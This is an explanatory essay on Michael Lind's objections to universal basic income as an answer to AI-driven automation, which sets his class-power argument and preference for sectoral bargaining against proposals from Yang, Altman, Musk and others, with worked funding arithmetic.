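# Michael Lind's critique of universal basic income as a response to automation

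## Michael Lind and the automation case for a basic income

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment from the state to every adult or citizen, with no work requirement and no means test. Several heads of artificial intelligence companies have recommended it, or something like it, for a future in which machines do most of the work. Michael Lind, an American political writer who teaches public affairs at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks this is the wrong remedy. Since the 1990s he has written books defending an American nationalism that he traces to Alexander Hamilton. In the two most relevant here, *The New Class War* (2020) and *Hell to Pay* (2023), he argues that workers have lost power over their wages and need to win it back. His disagreement with the executives over policy rests on a disagreement about how machines affect wages.

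### UBI and its relatives

The idea of a basic income is much older than computers. In 1797, Thomas Paine proposed a cash payment to citizens. Reformers have since proposed several other ways to get money to people who earn little, and people debating automation often confuse these proposals.

Under a negative income tax, the state sets an income cutoff and pays anyone below it a fixed share of the gap. If the cutoff is $24,000 a year and the share is one half, a person with no income gets $12,000. A person who earns $10,000 gets $7,000, half of the $14,000 gap, and ends up with $17,000. Under a UBI of $12,000 with a 50 percent tax on all earnings, the person who earns $10,000 keeps $5,000 of it, receives the $12,000, and also ends up with $17,000. For any earnings *y* below the cutoff, both schemes leave the person with $12,000 + 0.5*y*. But a UBI sends everyone a check and taxes much of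 it back, while a negative income tax pays only people with low incomes. This difference would matter under mass unemployment, because a negative income tax is fairly cheap while most people work but its cost rises as wages disappear, whereas the gross cost of a UBI stays the same.

A wage subsidy tops up low pay. The main American example is the earned income tax credit (EITC), which grows with a worker's earnings up to a point, levels off and then shrinks. Someone with no earnings gets nothing from it, so it is little use to a person permanently replaced by a machine. Under a job guarantee, the state offers paid work to anyone who wants it. In his 2018 American Affairs essay, *Classless Utopia versus Class Compromise*, Lind lists government as "employer of last resort" among the measures that could strengthen workers against employers.

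### The argument from automation

Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who sought the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, made the best-known political version of the automation argument. In *The War on Normal People* (2018), he proposed paying American adults $1,000 a month, which he called the Freedom Dividend, funded by a 10 percent value-added tax. The dividend would replace most existing welfare programs.

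The argument starts from the claim that machines will take over much of the work people now do. Yang pointed out that 49 percent of American workers hold jobs in five groups: clerical work, retail, food service, transportation and manufacturing. A few inventions could therefore affect a very large number of people. He also expected white-collar losses, such as among lawyers who review documents. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), predicting that software would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, do assembly-line work within the following decade, and eventually do almost everything, including scientific discovery.

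The obvious objection is that workers displaced by machines have found new jobs before. Farm workers moved to factories, and when factories needed fewer people, workers moved to offices and shops. Defenders of the argument answer that earlier machines could not do work that required thinking, whereas a machine that can learn will be able to do the new jobs too. Timing also matters, because new jobs that appear fifteen years later in another industry would do little for a 50-year-old truck driver. Yang doubted that Americans could keep ahead of automation by becoming lifelong learners.

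The argument depends most on its next step. Firms pay wages to get work done, but wages are also how most people get a share of what the economy produces. Americans earned $15.7 trillion in wages and benefits in 2025, according to Bureau of Economic Analysis figures cited by the technology investor Peter Diamandis in *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (2026). If firms stop needing the work, output may keep growing while most people lose this source of income. Altman wrote that the price of many kinds of labor would fall toward zero, that power would shift from labor to capital, and that most people would end up worse off unless policy changed.

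The income then has to come from somewhere else, and the owners of the machines will have the money. Altman proposed taxing companies and land. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in an essay that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labor on a large scale, long-term income support for much of the workforce will probably be necessary, and that taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for a UBI (quoted in Peter Knight, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, 2026). The lack of conditions follows fairly naturally, because a work requirement makes no sense where there is no work, and officials would have a hard time establishing whose job a machine had taken and whose had gone for other reasons.

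If the premises hold, this is a good argument for *some* new source of income, but a weaker one for Yang's plan. A thousand dollars a month is a base income for people who also earn wages, and as The New Republic's *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love* points out, advocates of cash programs usually present them as a bridge to better work. Diamandis calculates that $10,000 a year for each of the country's 269.8 million adults would cost $2.7 trillion. Yang's $12,000 would cost about $3.2 trillion, which is a very large sum to raise in taxes but, at roughly a fifth of what American workers now earn, far too little to replace wages.

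Many supporters of UBI would rather not base their case on automation at all. *AI is speeding up the deadline for basic income* (2026), from the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an association of researchers and advocates, grounds the policy in human flourishing, whether the economy is booming or shrinking. Its author thought Yang had made the automation argument too early. A person could therefore reject the technologists' entire forecast and still want a basic income.

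### From basic income to compute, shares and "high income"

Altman began as a fairly conventional supporter. In 2016, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he announced that he would help fund a study of basic income, and wrote that he was "fairly confident" some version of it would come at a national scale. By May 2024 he was considering "universal basic compute", in which, TechSpot reported, everybody would get a share of the computing power behind a future AI model to use, resell or donate to cancer research. He later told the podcaster Theo Von that he wanted people to own a share of whatever AI creates. *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) quotes him preferring "universal basic wealth" to basic income, and then objecting to the word "basic" too.

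In 2026 Altman said he no longer believed in UBI as much as he once had and now favored collective ownership "in compute or in equities or something else", as Nicolle Weeks reports in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*. By then OpenAI had launched *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of policy ideas that includes a Public Wealth Fund. The fund would invest on behalf of every citizen, and The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) describes direct dividends from AI-driven growth. How the fund would work is less clear, and Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* complains of "vague mechanisms". In July, the Financial Times reported that Altman had floated the idea of leading AI companies giving the government 5 percent of their equity, according to Moon (2026)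 in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*.

Owning a share in the AI companies differs from receiving a fixed payment because the owner gains when the companies do well and bears the risk that they do badly. The owner can use the share to pay rent only if it yields a dividend or they sell it.

In 2016, Elon Musk thought a basic income was more or less inevitable. He now speaks of a larger payment, a "universal high income", and in April 2026 he wrote that federal checks of this kind were the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. He argued that prices would not rise, because AI and robots would produce goods faster than the government created money. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) reproduces the post, which does not specify an amount or a tax.

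Musk's forecasts about work are hard to reconcile. Knight quotes him predicting that work will be optional in less than twenty years. At the White House on September 29, 2026, he again promised an age of abundance. When a reporter objected that people without jobs would not share in it, he answered that jobs have always changed (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*). He also argued that AI would increase the demand for human labor (Hilotin, 2026, *Elon Musk*). If he is right, most of the case for replacing wages disappears. In October, Musk promised every American child one share of SpaceX, his rocket and AI company, worth about $146 at the price Diamandis gives. As of late 2026, Altman wants the public to own part of the AI industry, while Musk wants the government to send people a great deal of money, on terms he has not set out.

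### Lind's two classes

Lind begins with the question of who has power over whom. In a January 2020 interview about *The New Class War* with Aaron Sibarium, an editor at The American Interest, he credited the theory behind the book to James Burnham, a Trotskyist who became one of the founders of postwar American conservatism. Marx had expected a struggle between workers and capitalists. Burnham, writing during the Second World War, thought that large corporations had already made this picture obsolete, because their shareholders were scattered and salaried executives ran them. Like Burnham, Lind counts professionals, experts, civil servants and the military among these managers. He calls the group the managerial elite, or overclass.

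Lind defines the working class as the majority who lack university degrees and live on wages. He is skeptical of talk of a property-owning middle class. He told Sibarium that most Americans could not last more than a few weeks without a wage or unemployment insurance, and that they are in effect renting their houses from the bank until they pay off the mortgage.

In the American Affairs essay, Lind defines a class as a group of families whose members tend to work in certain occupations and to marry one another, so that advantage passes from parents to children. On this view, income alone does not determine class, and a janitor who wins the lottery has not joined the elite. Lind cites an estimate that a family's economic advantage takes about six generations to disappear in the United States. He concludes that since few people will ever leave the working class, policy should improve the position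 of those who stay in it.

Lind's theory does not clearly define who belongs to the elite. He puts it at up to 30 percent of the population if it includes everyone with a degree, but says it may be no more than the top 10 or 15 percent. Those who count only under the broader definition include junior programmers, who have degrees but no authority over anyone, and whose jobs now look exposed to AI.

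Lind says the two classes kept a truce for about three decades after 1945. It grew out of wartime need, when the Roosevelt administration pressed firms to make deals with unions to secure war production, and union membership rose sharply. In 1950 the United Auto Workers reached an agreement with the big carmakers, known as the Treaty of Detroit. No more than a third of American workers ever belonged to unions, but these agreements served as models for other employers. Churches also gave working-class people some influence over the culture, and local party machines carried their complaints to Washington. Lind says such bodies supplied countervailing power, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's term for organized power that checks the power of large firms. The working class of 1960 was much the same set of people as that of 1930, he writes, "but with more money, more leisure, and better benefits".

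Then private-sector unions shrank, religious bodies lost influence, and the parties became what Lind calls brands for rich donors to buy. Employers also turned to what Lind calls labor arbitrage, which means raising profit by replacing workers with lower-paid ones, through offshoring or immigration, without raising productivity. A firm that closes a plant in the Midwest and opens one in Mexico with the same machines gets the same output per worker but pays lower wages.

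### What automation did

Lind does not deny that machines destroy jobs. He told Sibarium that, because of automation and productivity growth, most new working-class jobs are in hospitality, health care and retail, where pay is very low and unions are rare, and that the move out of unionized manufacturing has added to inequality. But he denies that technology determines what the remaining jobs pay.

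Lind disputes the view that wages follow "human capital", the skills and schooling that make a worker productive. On that view, pay rose rapidly after the war because education expanded, and the cure for low pay is more education. Lind objects that this cannot explain why inequality narrowed in the third quarter of the twentieth century and has widened since. He thinks bargaining power can, because it rose and fell at about the right times. His objection is weaker than he makes it sound, because a defender of the human capital view can reply that demand for skilled workers outran supply, so the reward for a degree grew even as more people earned one. Lind does not estimate how much of the change each cause accounts for.

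Lind asks what would have happened if the United States had imposed 100 percent tariffs and admitted no immigrants from the 1970s on. Automation might still have left fewer auto workers, he writes, but "they would probably be very well paid indeed". In this scenario, janitors, construction workers and health aides would also have earned more, because employers would have had to compete for them. Working-class customers would have paid more for these services, but their own higher wages would have made up part of the difference.

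This is conjecture, and parts of it are open to doubt. Higher wages give a carmaker a reason to buy more robots, so there might have been very few well-paid workers. But the example separates the number of workers an industry needs from what it has to pay them, which the technologists link in their argument. A small workforce that can stop the assembly line may be paid better than a large one that cannot.

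Technology matters more to Lind's argument than his emphasis on power might suggest. Automation weakened workers' bargaining position by moving them from unionized workplaces to ones without unions, and he attributes the low pay in their new jobs to this lack of organization. A janitor bargaining alone has no leverage over a company of 500 people, whatever equipment the company uses.

Lind was talking about factory machinery and cheap foreign labor, some years before the present AI systems, so applying his argument to AI is an inference. The natural inference is that AI will hold down pay wherever employers can use it to threaten unorganized workers, and much less where workers can bargain as a group. This holds only while firms still need some workers, because an employer loses nothing when workers it doesn't need go on strike.

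Someone can accept this diagnosis and still support UBI. The technology writer Max Read, in *Whatever happened to U.B.I.?*, also thinks that the effect of automation depends on the balance of power between labor and capital. He supports a guaranteed income for that reason, since people with some money coming in can turn down a bad wage. Yang made much the same argument for his $1,000 a month. Lind, by contrast, sees such a payment as the rich paying workers to keep quiet.

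## Lind's objections to universal basic income

Lind set out his objections to UBI most fully in his 2020 interview with Sibarium and in *Palliative Liberalism Can’t Cure Our Ailing Working Class*, an essay adapted from *The New Class War* that The American Conservative published the same year. He thinks a basic income would degrade its recipients, that the rich would refuse to pay for it, that the money would not last, and that the idea belongs to the free-market right. Both pieces predate ChatGPT, so applying them to today's AI companies is an inference.

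### The bribe

Lind argues that anyone who works 40 hours a week should be able to live on the wage. If employers pay too little and the rich make up for it with a check, he says, they are treating a few chief executives as the only productive people in the country and everyone else as parasites, whom they pay "to bribe them into silence". He finds this humiliating to workers. He also considers it aristocratic rather than republican, even if everyone else is compensated, because he takes republican government to mean that ordinary people have power of their own and can check the powerful.

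This is partly a claim about why rich people support UBI and partly a claim about how the money would affect recipients, and the two claims need different evidence.

There is some evidence about technologists' motives. Tamay Besiroglu is a founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work within 30 years. The New Republic reports that he has tried to reassure people who fear that future by saying that AI will create enough wealth to give laid-off workers a basic income. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a public fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. In *Basic Income Is Posthumanist*, the AI ethicist Bryson (2025) is harsher than Lind, suggesting that some technologists like basic income because they think most people's endeavors are worthless, so giving them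 money seems humane.

But someone who sincerely worried about the workers they were about to displace would say much the same things as someone who wanted to keep those workers quiet. Their conduct would be better evidence of their motives, such as whether they fight unions in their own companies or still like the payment when it comes with votes on the board.

OpenResearch, which grew out of the basic income project Altman announced in 2016, has come close to testing the effect of the money. It compared 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month from non-profits for three years with 2,000 others who received $50 a month. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, the larger payment did not significantly change voting, party loyalty or trust in institutions. The academic paper on the experiment, *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, rules out an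 effect on turnout as large as the gap normally found between people whose incomes differ by that much. It also gives some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important. In another American study, *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*, cash transfers did not change parents' voting but made children from poorer families more likely to vote as adults.

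So the money did not make people politically passive. But the OpenResearch payments were temporary and private, and these findings do not cover strikes or union drives, which are closer to Lind's concerns. One result offers his argument some support: recipients came to view their state governors slightly more favorably, though the governors had nothing to do with the payments, perhaps because people in a better mood think better of whoever is in office. A government that made the payments itself might benefit more. But people who depend on a public payment can also defend it very loudly. Boston Review (2023) recalls that President Eisenhower predicted in 1954 that any party that tried to abolish Social Security would disappear from American politics.

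Liu, in *Beyond Redistribution*, makes a version of Lind's charge that is more convincing than the talk of bribes because it does not depend on the motives of UBI's supporters. Executives decide which warehouse tasks to automate, and they chose to replace cashiers with self-checkout machines to cut labor costs. Talk of UBI makes the resulting job losses seem inevitable and leaves the state to compensate people afterward. Firms may then automate more aggressively because they know the state will look after the workers. However, this is an objection to relying on UBI alone, and Liu accepts that the payments could reduce inequality.

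The main reply to the dignity objection is that a dividend people are owed is not charity. Paine called his payment "a compensation in part" for the natural inheritance that each person lost when land became private property. Michael Tubbs, a former mayor of Stockton, California, applies the same reasoning to AI, treating a dividend as the companies' payment for something they used. He told The New Republic that everyone should own a stake in AI because everyone's data and experience create its worth.

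Lind does not seem to think living on public money is humiliating in itself, because he objects to cutting Social Security, on which he says most retired Americans depend almost entirely. He could answer that workers earn their benefits through their contributions. But most Americans at any given time have no job, as Bruenig (2026) stresses in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*. Many are children, retired people or full-time caregivers. Existing programs already support many of them, and hardly anyone calls them parasites.

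Republican thinkers were also less hostile to payments than Lind implies. Many held that people need their own property to be free from someone else's arbitrary will, and in a country of wage earners a secure income could partly serve the same purpose. But it is difficult to make the income secure, because, as Bryson points out, a government that ran short of money could cut off the payments. A legal right therefore addresses the insult better than the dependence, because recipients would still need enough political power to defend the right, and Lind thinks they have lost that power.

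### Who would pay

Lind suggested to Sibarium that billionaires who hide their income in the Cayman Islands would not agree to a tax to fund payments of $12,000 a year to everyone. He did not expect Congress to raise taxes on people who earn $100,000 or $200,000 either.

Paying that to about 270 million adults has a gross cost of some $3.2 trillion a year, or roughly a tenth of GDP. This figure exaggerates the burden, because many of the people who receive the money would also pay the tax. Take a country of five adults, in which a 20 percent tax on earnings pays for a $12,000 basic income:

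| Earnings | Tax | Basic income | Net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $12,000 | +$12,000 |
| $20,000 | $4,000 | $12,000 | +$8,000 |
| $40,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 | +$4,000 |
| $80,000 | $16,000 | $12,000 | −$4,000 |
| $160,000 | $32,000 | $12,000 | −$20,000 |

The government sends out $60,000, but only $24,000 moves from richer people to poorer ones. A person who earns *y* and pays tax at rate *t* gains $12,000 − *ty*, so they break even at earnings of $12,000/*t*, which here is $60,000.

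The real American numbers are fairly close to these. Workers earned $15.7 trillion in wages and benefits in 2025, so a flat tax of about 21 percent on all of it would cover the $3.2 trillion, and someone earning about $58,000 would break even. How much money would change hands depends on how unequal earnings are, but it would be far less than $3.2 trillion.

Lind's objection still applies in a different form, because the net cost is low only if almost everyone pays the tax. The person earning $80,000 loses $4,000 and belongs to the group whose taxes he thinks Congress will never raise. Everyone would also owe about 20 cents more in tax on each dollar they earned. If only billionaires paid, the tax would offset almost none of the payments other people received, and billionaires would have to cover nearly all of the $3.2 trillion every year.

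A UBI would also be harder to fund in the future that the technologists describe, since its net cost is lowest when most people have jobs and need it least. If AI cut total wages in half, the same tax would need a rate of about 41 percent, and if wages disappeared, the tax would raise nothing.

The Guardian's *Why universal basic income still can't meet the challenges* (2025) estimates that replacing wages by giving every adult $53,000, the median earnings of American workers, would cost over $14 trillion, or about 45 percent of GDP. Two parents with two children living on Yang's dividend alone would fall 25 percent below the poverty line. The historian Anton Jäger, interviewed by Steinmetz-Jenkins in *Why These Leftists Oppose Free Money*, describes the problem as permanent, saying that "affordable schemes are insufficient, and sufficient schemes are unaffordable".

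Politics has mostly gone the way Lind expected. Congress sent most adults $1,200 in 2020 and followed it with two more payments, but it let these emergency measures end. In 2016, 77 percent of Swiss voters rejected a basic income. Some rich people have become more willing in principle to be taxed, since Altman and Amodei now suggest taxes on companies like their own.

### Profits that may not last

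If automation left too little in wages to tax, much of the money for a basic income would have to come from profits. Lind doubts that profits would stay high enough. He argues in The American Conservative that large cash transfers depend on rents, or income above what competition would allow. Supporters assume that the rest of the world will keep paying high rents to American technology and finance, and that the tycoons will gladly share them. But patents expire, foreign rivals steal ideas or develop their own, and advanced products become ordinary commodities. San Francisco, New York and London can pay for public services out of such rents, he says, but a country of a third of a billion people cannot. Stock and property booms can hide the problem until prices fall.

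AI companies are a good test of this, and the results so far are mixed. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Yet the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to a loss of $567 million, mainly because it bought computing power under short-term commitments, which cost more than its multi-year deals. Costs also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for an employee donation program, so the loss looks worse than it was. But price cuts and discounts, the kind of erosion Lind had in mind, also took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters.

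The size of Anthropic's revenue is a bigger problem for a basic income than the loss. If the government had taken all of Anthropic's revenue that quarter, it could have given each American adult $63. Yang's dividend would have paid them $3,000 in the same period. Anthropic is only one company, and its revenue is growing extremely fast, but a national basic income would need a much larger tax base than the AI labs.

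This suggests a reply to Lind. When competition pushes down an AI company's prices, its customers keep some of the money the company would have earned, and the owners of scarce computing power take some. A tax on AI labs would miss these gains, but a tax on all profits, on land or on consumption could reach many of them. Yang's value-added tax, for instance, would not depend on any one company staying rich. The argument about rents is therefore strong against a basic income funded by a few AI companies but much weaker against one funded by a broad tax, although a broad tax again raises the problem of voters who do not want to pay.

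Lind's worry about asset prices also looks reasonable. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn, and calls the financing of AI investment "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank estimates that large technology firms will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. The Bank does not predict a crash, and it credits AI investment with supporting world growth. But a household that pays its rent from an AI dividend has good reason to care about swings that a pension fund could wait out.

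That risk matters for the public wealth funds now under discussion. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to create one that would pay dividends and provide money for housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The companies it covers would make a one-time transfer of half their equity, and IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) cites congressional researchers who expect constitutional challenges. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, values the fund at $7 trillion.

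If the fund paid out 4 percent of its value each year, every adult would get about $1,040. If the same companies gave up 5 percent of their equity, the figure Altman has suggested, the payment would be about $104. A fund would need about $81 trillion to cover the full $12,000. These are rough calculations, and the shares could rise a great deal or fall.

Cameron also objects that AI companies are a poor comparison for the industries behind the wealth funds of Norway and Alaska, which Sanders cites as precedents. Norway invests its oil money in thousands of foreign companies, so its savings no longer depend on oil. A fund of AI shares would still depend on the industry that funded it, at least until it sold some of the shares and bought other assets.

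The Sanders bill would give the government votes and seats on company boards, which a monthly check would not. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of public stakes overlook such "civic dividends". The bill might only partly satisfy Lind, because a seven-member commission would run the fund. He told Sibarium that he distrusts agencies of insulated experts and prefers bodies on which working people have representatives.

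### Friedman's idea and labor's

Lind also points to past supporters of cash payments. The economist Milton Friedman and the writer Charles Murray, both libertarians, proposed a form of basic income to replace most social programs. Labor liberals and social democrats, he writes, usually preferred higher pre-tax wages, public job guarantees, and services such as universal health care.

Jäger and the sociologist Daniel Zamora Vargas wrote a history of the idea, *Welfare for Markets* (2023), and much of it supports Lind. They reject the popular account that starts with Paine, who wanted a single payment, enough to "buy a cow, and implements to cultivate a few acres of land". They trace the modern idea to Friedman's negative income tax, which he worked out at the US Treasury between 1941 and 1943. He had worked on household surveys for the New Deal, where he had to decide which purchases counted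 as necessities. It seemed simpler to him to give people money and let them choose. *The Limits of Basic Income*, in American Affairs, explains that he also hoped a minimum income would reduce the pressure for full employment policies and public health care.

Labor did also prefer jobs and wages. Britain's Labour Party rejected early cash schemes after the First World War, and in the United States the union leader A. Philip Randolph made full employment central to the struggle for civil rights. By 1967, however, Martin Luther King had come to favor shifting attention from "putting people to work to enabling people to consume".

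The history is more complicated than Lind suggests. James Boggs, a Detroit autoworker who had watched automation destroy jobs in his plant, argued in 1963 that everyone had a right to a full life "whether he is working or not". Mothers on welfare organized in 1966 to demand payments without work requirements. John Kenneth Galbraith, from whom Lind takes the idea of countervailing power, supported a guaranteed income, as did Milton Friedman. Andy Stern, who led the Service Employees International Union until 2010, proposed a basic income of $1,000 a month in his book *Raising the Floor* (2016) because he no longer believed that unions could protect workers from technology by bargaining alone.

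Employers have not acted as if a guaranteed income would benefit them. President Nixon proposed guaranteeing families a minimum of $1,600 a year, and the bill passed the House in 1970 but failed in the Senate. Welfare mothers opposed it as too small, while the US Chamber of Commerce objected that it would weaken the incentive to work. Boston Review argues that basic income always seems close but never arrives because employers will resist any payment large enough to let people do without a job.

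The origin of the idea matters less than which programs a particular plan would abolish. Friedman wanted cash to replace Social Security. Yang's campaign plan would have kept programs such as food stamps but made the people on them choose between those benefits and the dividend. This lowered the plan's cost and left some poor families with little or no gain. Recipients could have kept Social Security and health coverage along with the dividend. Lind's objection therefore applies fully to Friedman's plan and only in part to Yang's. It does not apply to a payment on top of all existing benefits, which many supporters on the left want, though that version has no savings to offset its cost.

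### The "workerless paradise"

Lind dismisses UBI along with several other remedies, which he calls "palliative liberalism", a term he borrows from the writer Daniel McCarthy. He compares them to aspirin for cancer because they relieve the symptoms but leave the imbalance of power alone. The Washington Examiner's *Michael Lind’s class war* quotes a passage from the book in which he says they "anesthetize the population to the pain of low wages and rising inequality".

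Lind objects more broadly that these remedies offer workers a way to stop being workers, as though earning a wage were shameful. Supporters of more education want to turn them into professionals, supporters of what he calls universal capitalism want to turn them into investors, and opponents of monopoly want to turn them into small-business owners. "The neoliberal utopia is a workerless paradise," he writes. Small firms in particular are a poor alternative, since in 2007 those with fewer than ten workers employed 20 percent of the American workforce but 42 percent of its low-wage workers. He also does not see how breaking up Facebook would help its janitors bargain.

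The complaint fits UBI less well than the others, because someone who cleans offices and receives a UBI of $12,000 a year is still a cleaner. It fits Altman's newer proposals better, because giving everyone shares in AI companies would make them all investors. Lind is also a little unfair to workers who see nothing shameful in a bad job but want to leave it, or want their children to. He meant the phrase sarcastically, but Musk, who expects work to become optional, predicts something very similar.

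As long as the jobs exist, though, Lind's point is hard to refute. If a janitor retrains as a programmer or opens a shop, the building still needs a janitor, and the next one will start on the same wage.

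## Lind's alternative: higher wages through bargaining

In *Hell to Pay* (2023), Lind tries to explain why the janitor's wage is so low. He argues that employers have spent decades weakening workers' bargaining power, that many jobs now pay less than people can live on, and that taxpayers make up the difference. He calls this the low-wage/high-welfare model.

### A wage in two parts

Lind argues that employers have done more than fight unions. In a review of the book for Commonweal, the labor historian Joseph McCartin cites agreements between firms not to hire each other's staff, and non-compete clauses, which stop an estimated 18 percent of American workers from taking similar work elsewhere. More than half of non-union private-sector workers have had to waive the right to sue their employer. Each of these practices takes away a threat that workers could use in bargaining.

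Lind argues that bargaining power matters more than skill. He told Sean Speer of The Hub, a Canadian publication, that American car workers were poor in the 1920s and comfortable by the 1950s, although the job took much the same skills. He attributed the change to their union. But American factories also produced far more per worker by the 1950s, which gave the union more to bargain over. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out in its review of the book that the two explanations are compatible, since a worker whom other firms want to hire can hold out for higher pay.

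When wages fall short, means-tested benefits such as food stamps, housing vouchers and the EITC fill the gap. Lind told Schechtman in *Wage Suppression and the Fate of the Republic* that between a fifth and a quarter of American workers live with someone who depends on such benefits. The American Conservative's *Working Poor Need Mutual Aid* (2023) explains that "high welfare" means benefits make up a large share of a poor worker's income, typically about half by Lind's estimate. He does not mean that the benefits are generous. He says employers know that workers rely on them, and that for a while Walmart gave low-paid staff guides to applying for food stamps.

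Some invented figures show why he cares where the money comes from. Take a cleaner who works 40 hours a week all year:

| | Low wage and benefits | Higher wage |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $10 | $13 |
| Wages for 2,080 hours | $20,800 | $27,040 |
| Means-tested benefits | $6,000 | $0 |
| Total income | $26,800 | $27,040 |

The cleaner's income is almost the same either way. But at $10 an hour, taxpayers provide $6,000 of it. Congress can cut that amount, and the cleaner may lose some of it by earning more. At $13, the employer pays an extra $6,240 and probably passes part of the cost on to customers. If a union contract sets the wage, the employer can't lower it at will.

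The employer can still cut hours, though. At $13 an hour, the cleaner would be worse off than before if they lost 19 hours of work, about half a week, over the whole year. The Cato Institute's review raises the more serious possibility that firms required to pay a living wage will hire fewer people, leaving taxpayers to support those without jobs entirely. Lind's comparison works only if most workers keep their jobs and most of their hours.

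Lind judges a benefit by whether it strengthens or weakens workers' bargaining power. He told Speer that the EITC fails this test because it helps people only after they have accepted a badly paid job. He makes the same criticism of UBI. He told Schechtman that if the state gave everyone $12,000 a year, employers could offer only $5,000 on top.

But this criticism does not necessarily apply to an unconditional payment. Unlike the EITC, a UBI would also go to the person who turned down the $5,000 offer, and it would not shrink when someone got a raise. It could do better on Lind's own test than the programs he compares it to, depending on how long people could live on it.

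### Welfare, insurance and services

According to Quillette's *The Real Cost of Cheap Labour*, Lind wants less means-tested welfare and more social insurance, and he does not count universal services as welfare. He accepts health care that everyone can use and pensions that workers earn by contributing, but he sees food stamps for people in full-time jobs as a sign that something has gone wrong.

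Employer subsidies alone cannot justify this distinction. Public health care also relieves employers of a cost, since they no longer need to offer insurance to attract staff. Lind gives another, moral reason in his essay *On contributory social insurance and the American work ethic*. He argues that most people think members of a community owe it some effort, paid or unpaid. They therefore see a benefit they have worked for as different from one they have not, even when the government pays both.

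Contributions also protect the benefit. Lind quotes Franklin Roosevelt, who said he had put payroll taxes into the system so that "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". In 2021 workers paid the tax only on their first $142,800 of earnings, so someone earning $500,000 paid about three times as much as someone earning $50,000. Critics call this regressive, but Lind considers it a strength because rich people who pay on the same terms as everyone else cannot threaten to stop funding the system.

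This is his best answer to the problem of depending on the state, because it gives recipients a claim that politicians have found hard to take away. It does less for people who have rarely had paid work, and the Cato Institute's review complains that he ignores the existing programs' financial troubles.

Oren Cass, chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass, has used Lind's distinction against supporters of UBI. Cass had already been arguing with Ed Dolan of the Niskanen Center, who proposed a grant that would pay each adult $6,200 and each child $4,500, so that two parents with two children would get $21,400. Dolan described it as part of a system of social insurance. In American Compass, Cass objected that a payment from general taxes to everyone, including people who had never worked, was simply a universal basic income. When Lind's essay came out, Cass wrote there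 that it supplied the vocabulary to explain why descriptions like Dolan's were wrong.

Dolan replied, also in American Compass, that his grant redistributes income only in the way that fire insurance redistributes it to people whose houses burn down. Once taxes are counted, a UBI does move money toward people who lose their earnings, much as insurance would, although an insurer does not send a check to every policyholder. Cass is right that nobody has to pay in before receiving a UBI. The two sides mostly agree on what the payment would do, but disagree about whether people should have to earn it.

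### How pay would rise

Under the Wagner Act of 1935, American workers organize mostly one workplace at a time. Lind told Speer that this did little harm when three companies dominated the car industry but is hopeless at Amazon or Starbucks, where employees have to win recognition warehouse by warehouse or café by café. He favors sectoral bargaining, in which representatives of all the workers in an industry negotiate with all its employers. A café owner could then raise wages without losing customers to a lower-paying rival, because the rival would have to pay the same.

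Bargaining for higher wages would not require most workers to join a union. Few workers in France do, but Kenworthy notes in *How to ensure rising incomes when labor unions are weak* that the law there extends union agreements to workers outside the unions.

Lind's legal route to this system is less convincing. He would extend the Railway Labor Act of 1926, which governs railroads and airlines. McCartin answers that the act never produced sectoral bargaining in the airlines, and that the form it produced on the railroads lacks leverage because the act makes striking almost impossible. Railroad unions ran into this limit in their 2022 dispute with the companies. The act is a strange model for Lind to choose, since he thinks wages depend on power.

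For small firms, Lind proposes wage boards. A governor or mayor appoints representatives of employers, workers, and sometimes consumers or the government, and the board sets minimum pay for an industry such as fast food. According to the LPE Project, American wage boards suffered a severe setback in 1949, when Southern Democrats joined Republicans to get rid of them. Much later, the Fight for $15 campaign pressed New York State to convene a board for fast-food workers under a dormant minimum wage law.

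*Raising Middle-Class Pay and Working Conditions through Sectoral Standards* estimates that moderate pay floors, set industry by industry, could erase about half of the increase in American wage inequality since 1980, though nobody has yet tried the policy on this scale. Where unions are weak, the proposal would choose worker members at random, as juries are chosen. These members might set a fair wage, but they would have no organization behind them, and Lind's central argument is that workers need one.

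Lind also wants labor to be scarce. When employers have to compete for workers, pay rises even without a union, so he would limit offshoring and low-wage immigration. He told Schechtman that without limits on offshoring, pro-worker laws will fail in any industry that can move production abroad. He would still welcome refugees and admit more skilled workers than the country does now.

The same reasoning makes him suspicious of policies that most people do not connect with wages. He told Speer that employers like subsidized daycare because it brings mothers of young children into the labor market, and like cuts to Social Security because they keep older people working. He may be right about the employers, but some mothers and older people want these jobs, and he hardly mentions that a policy that raises wages by keeping them out would hurt them.

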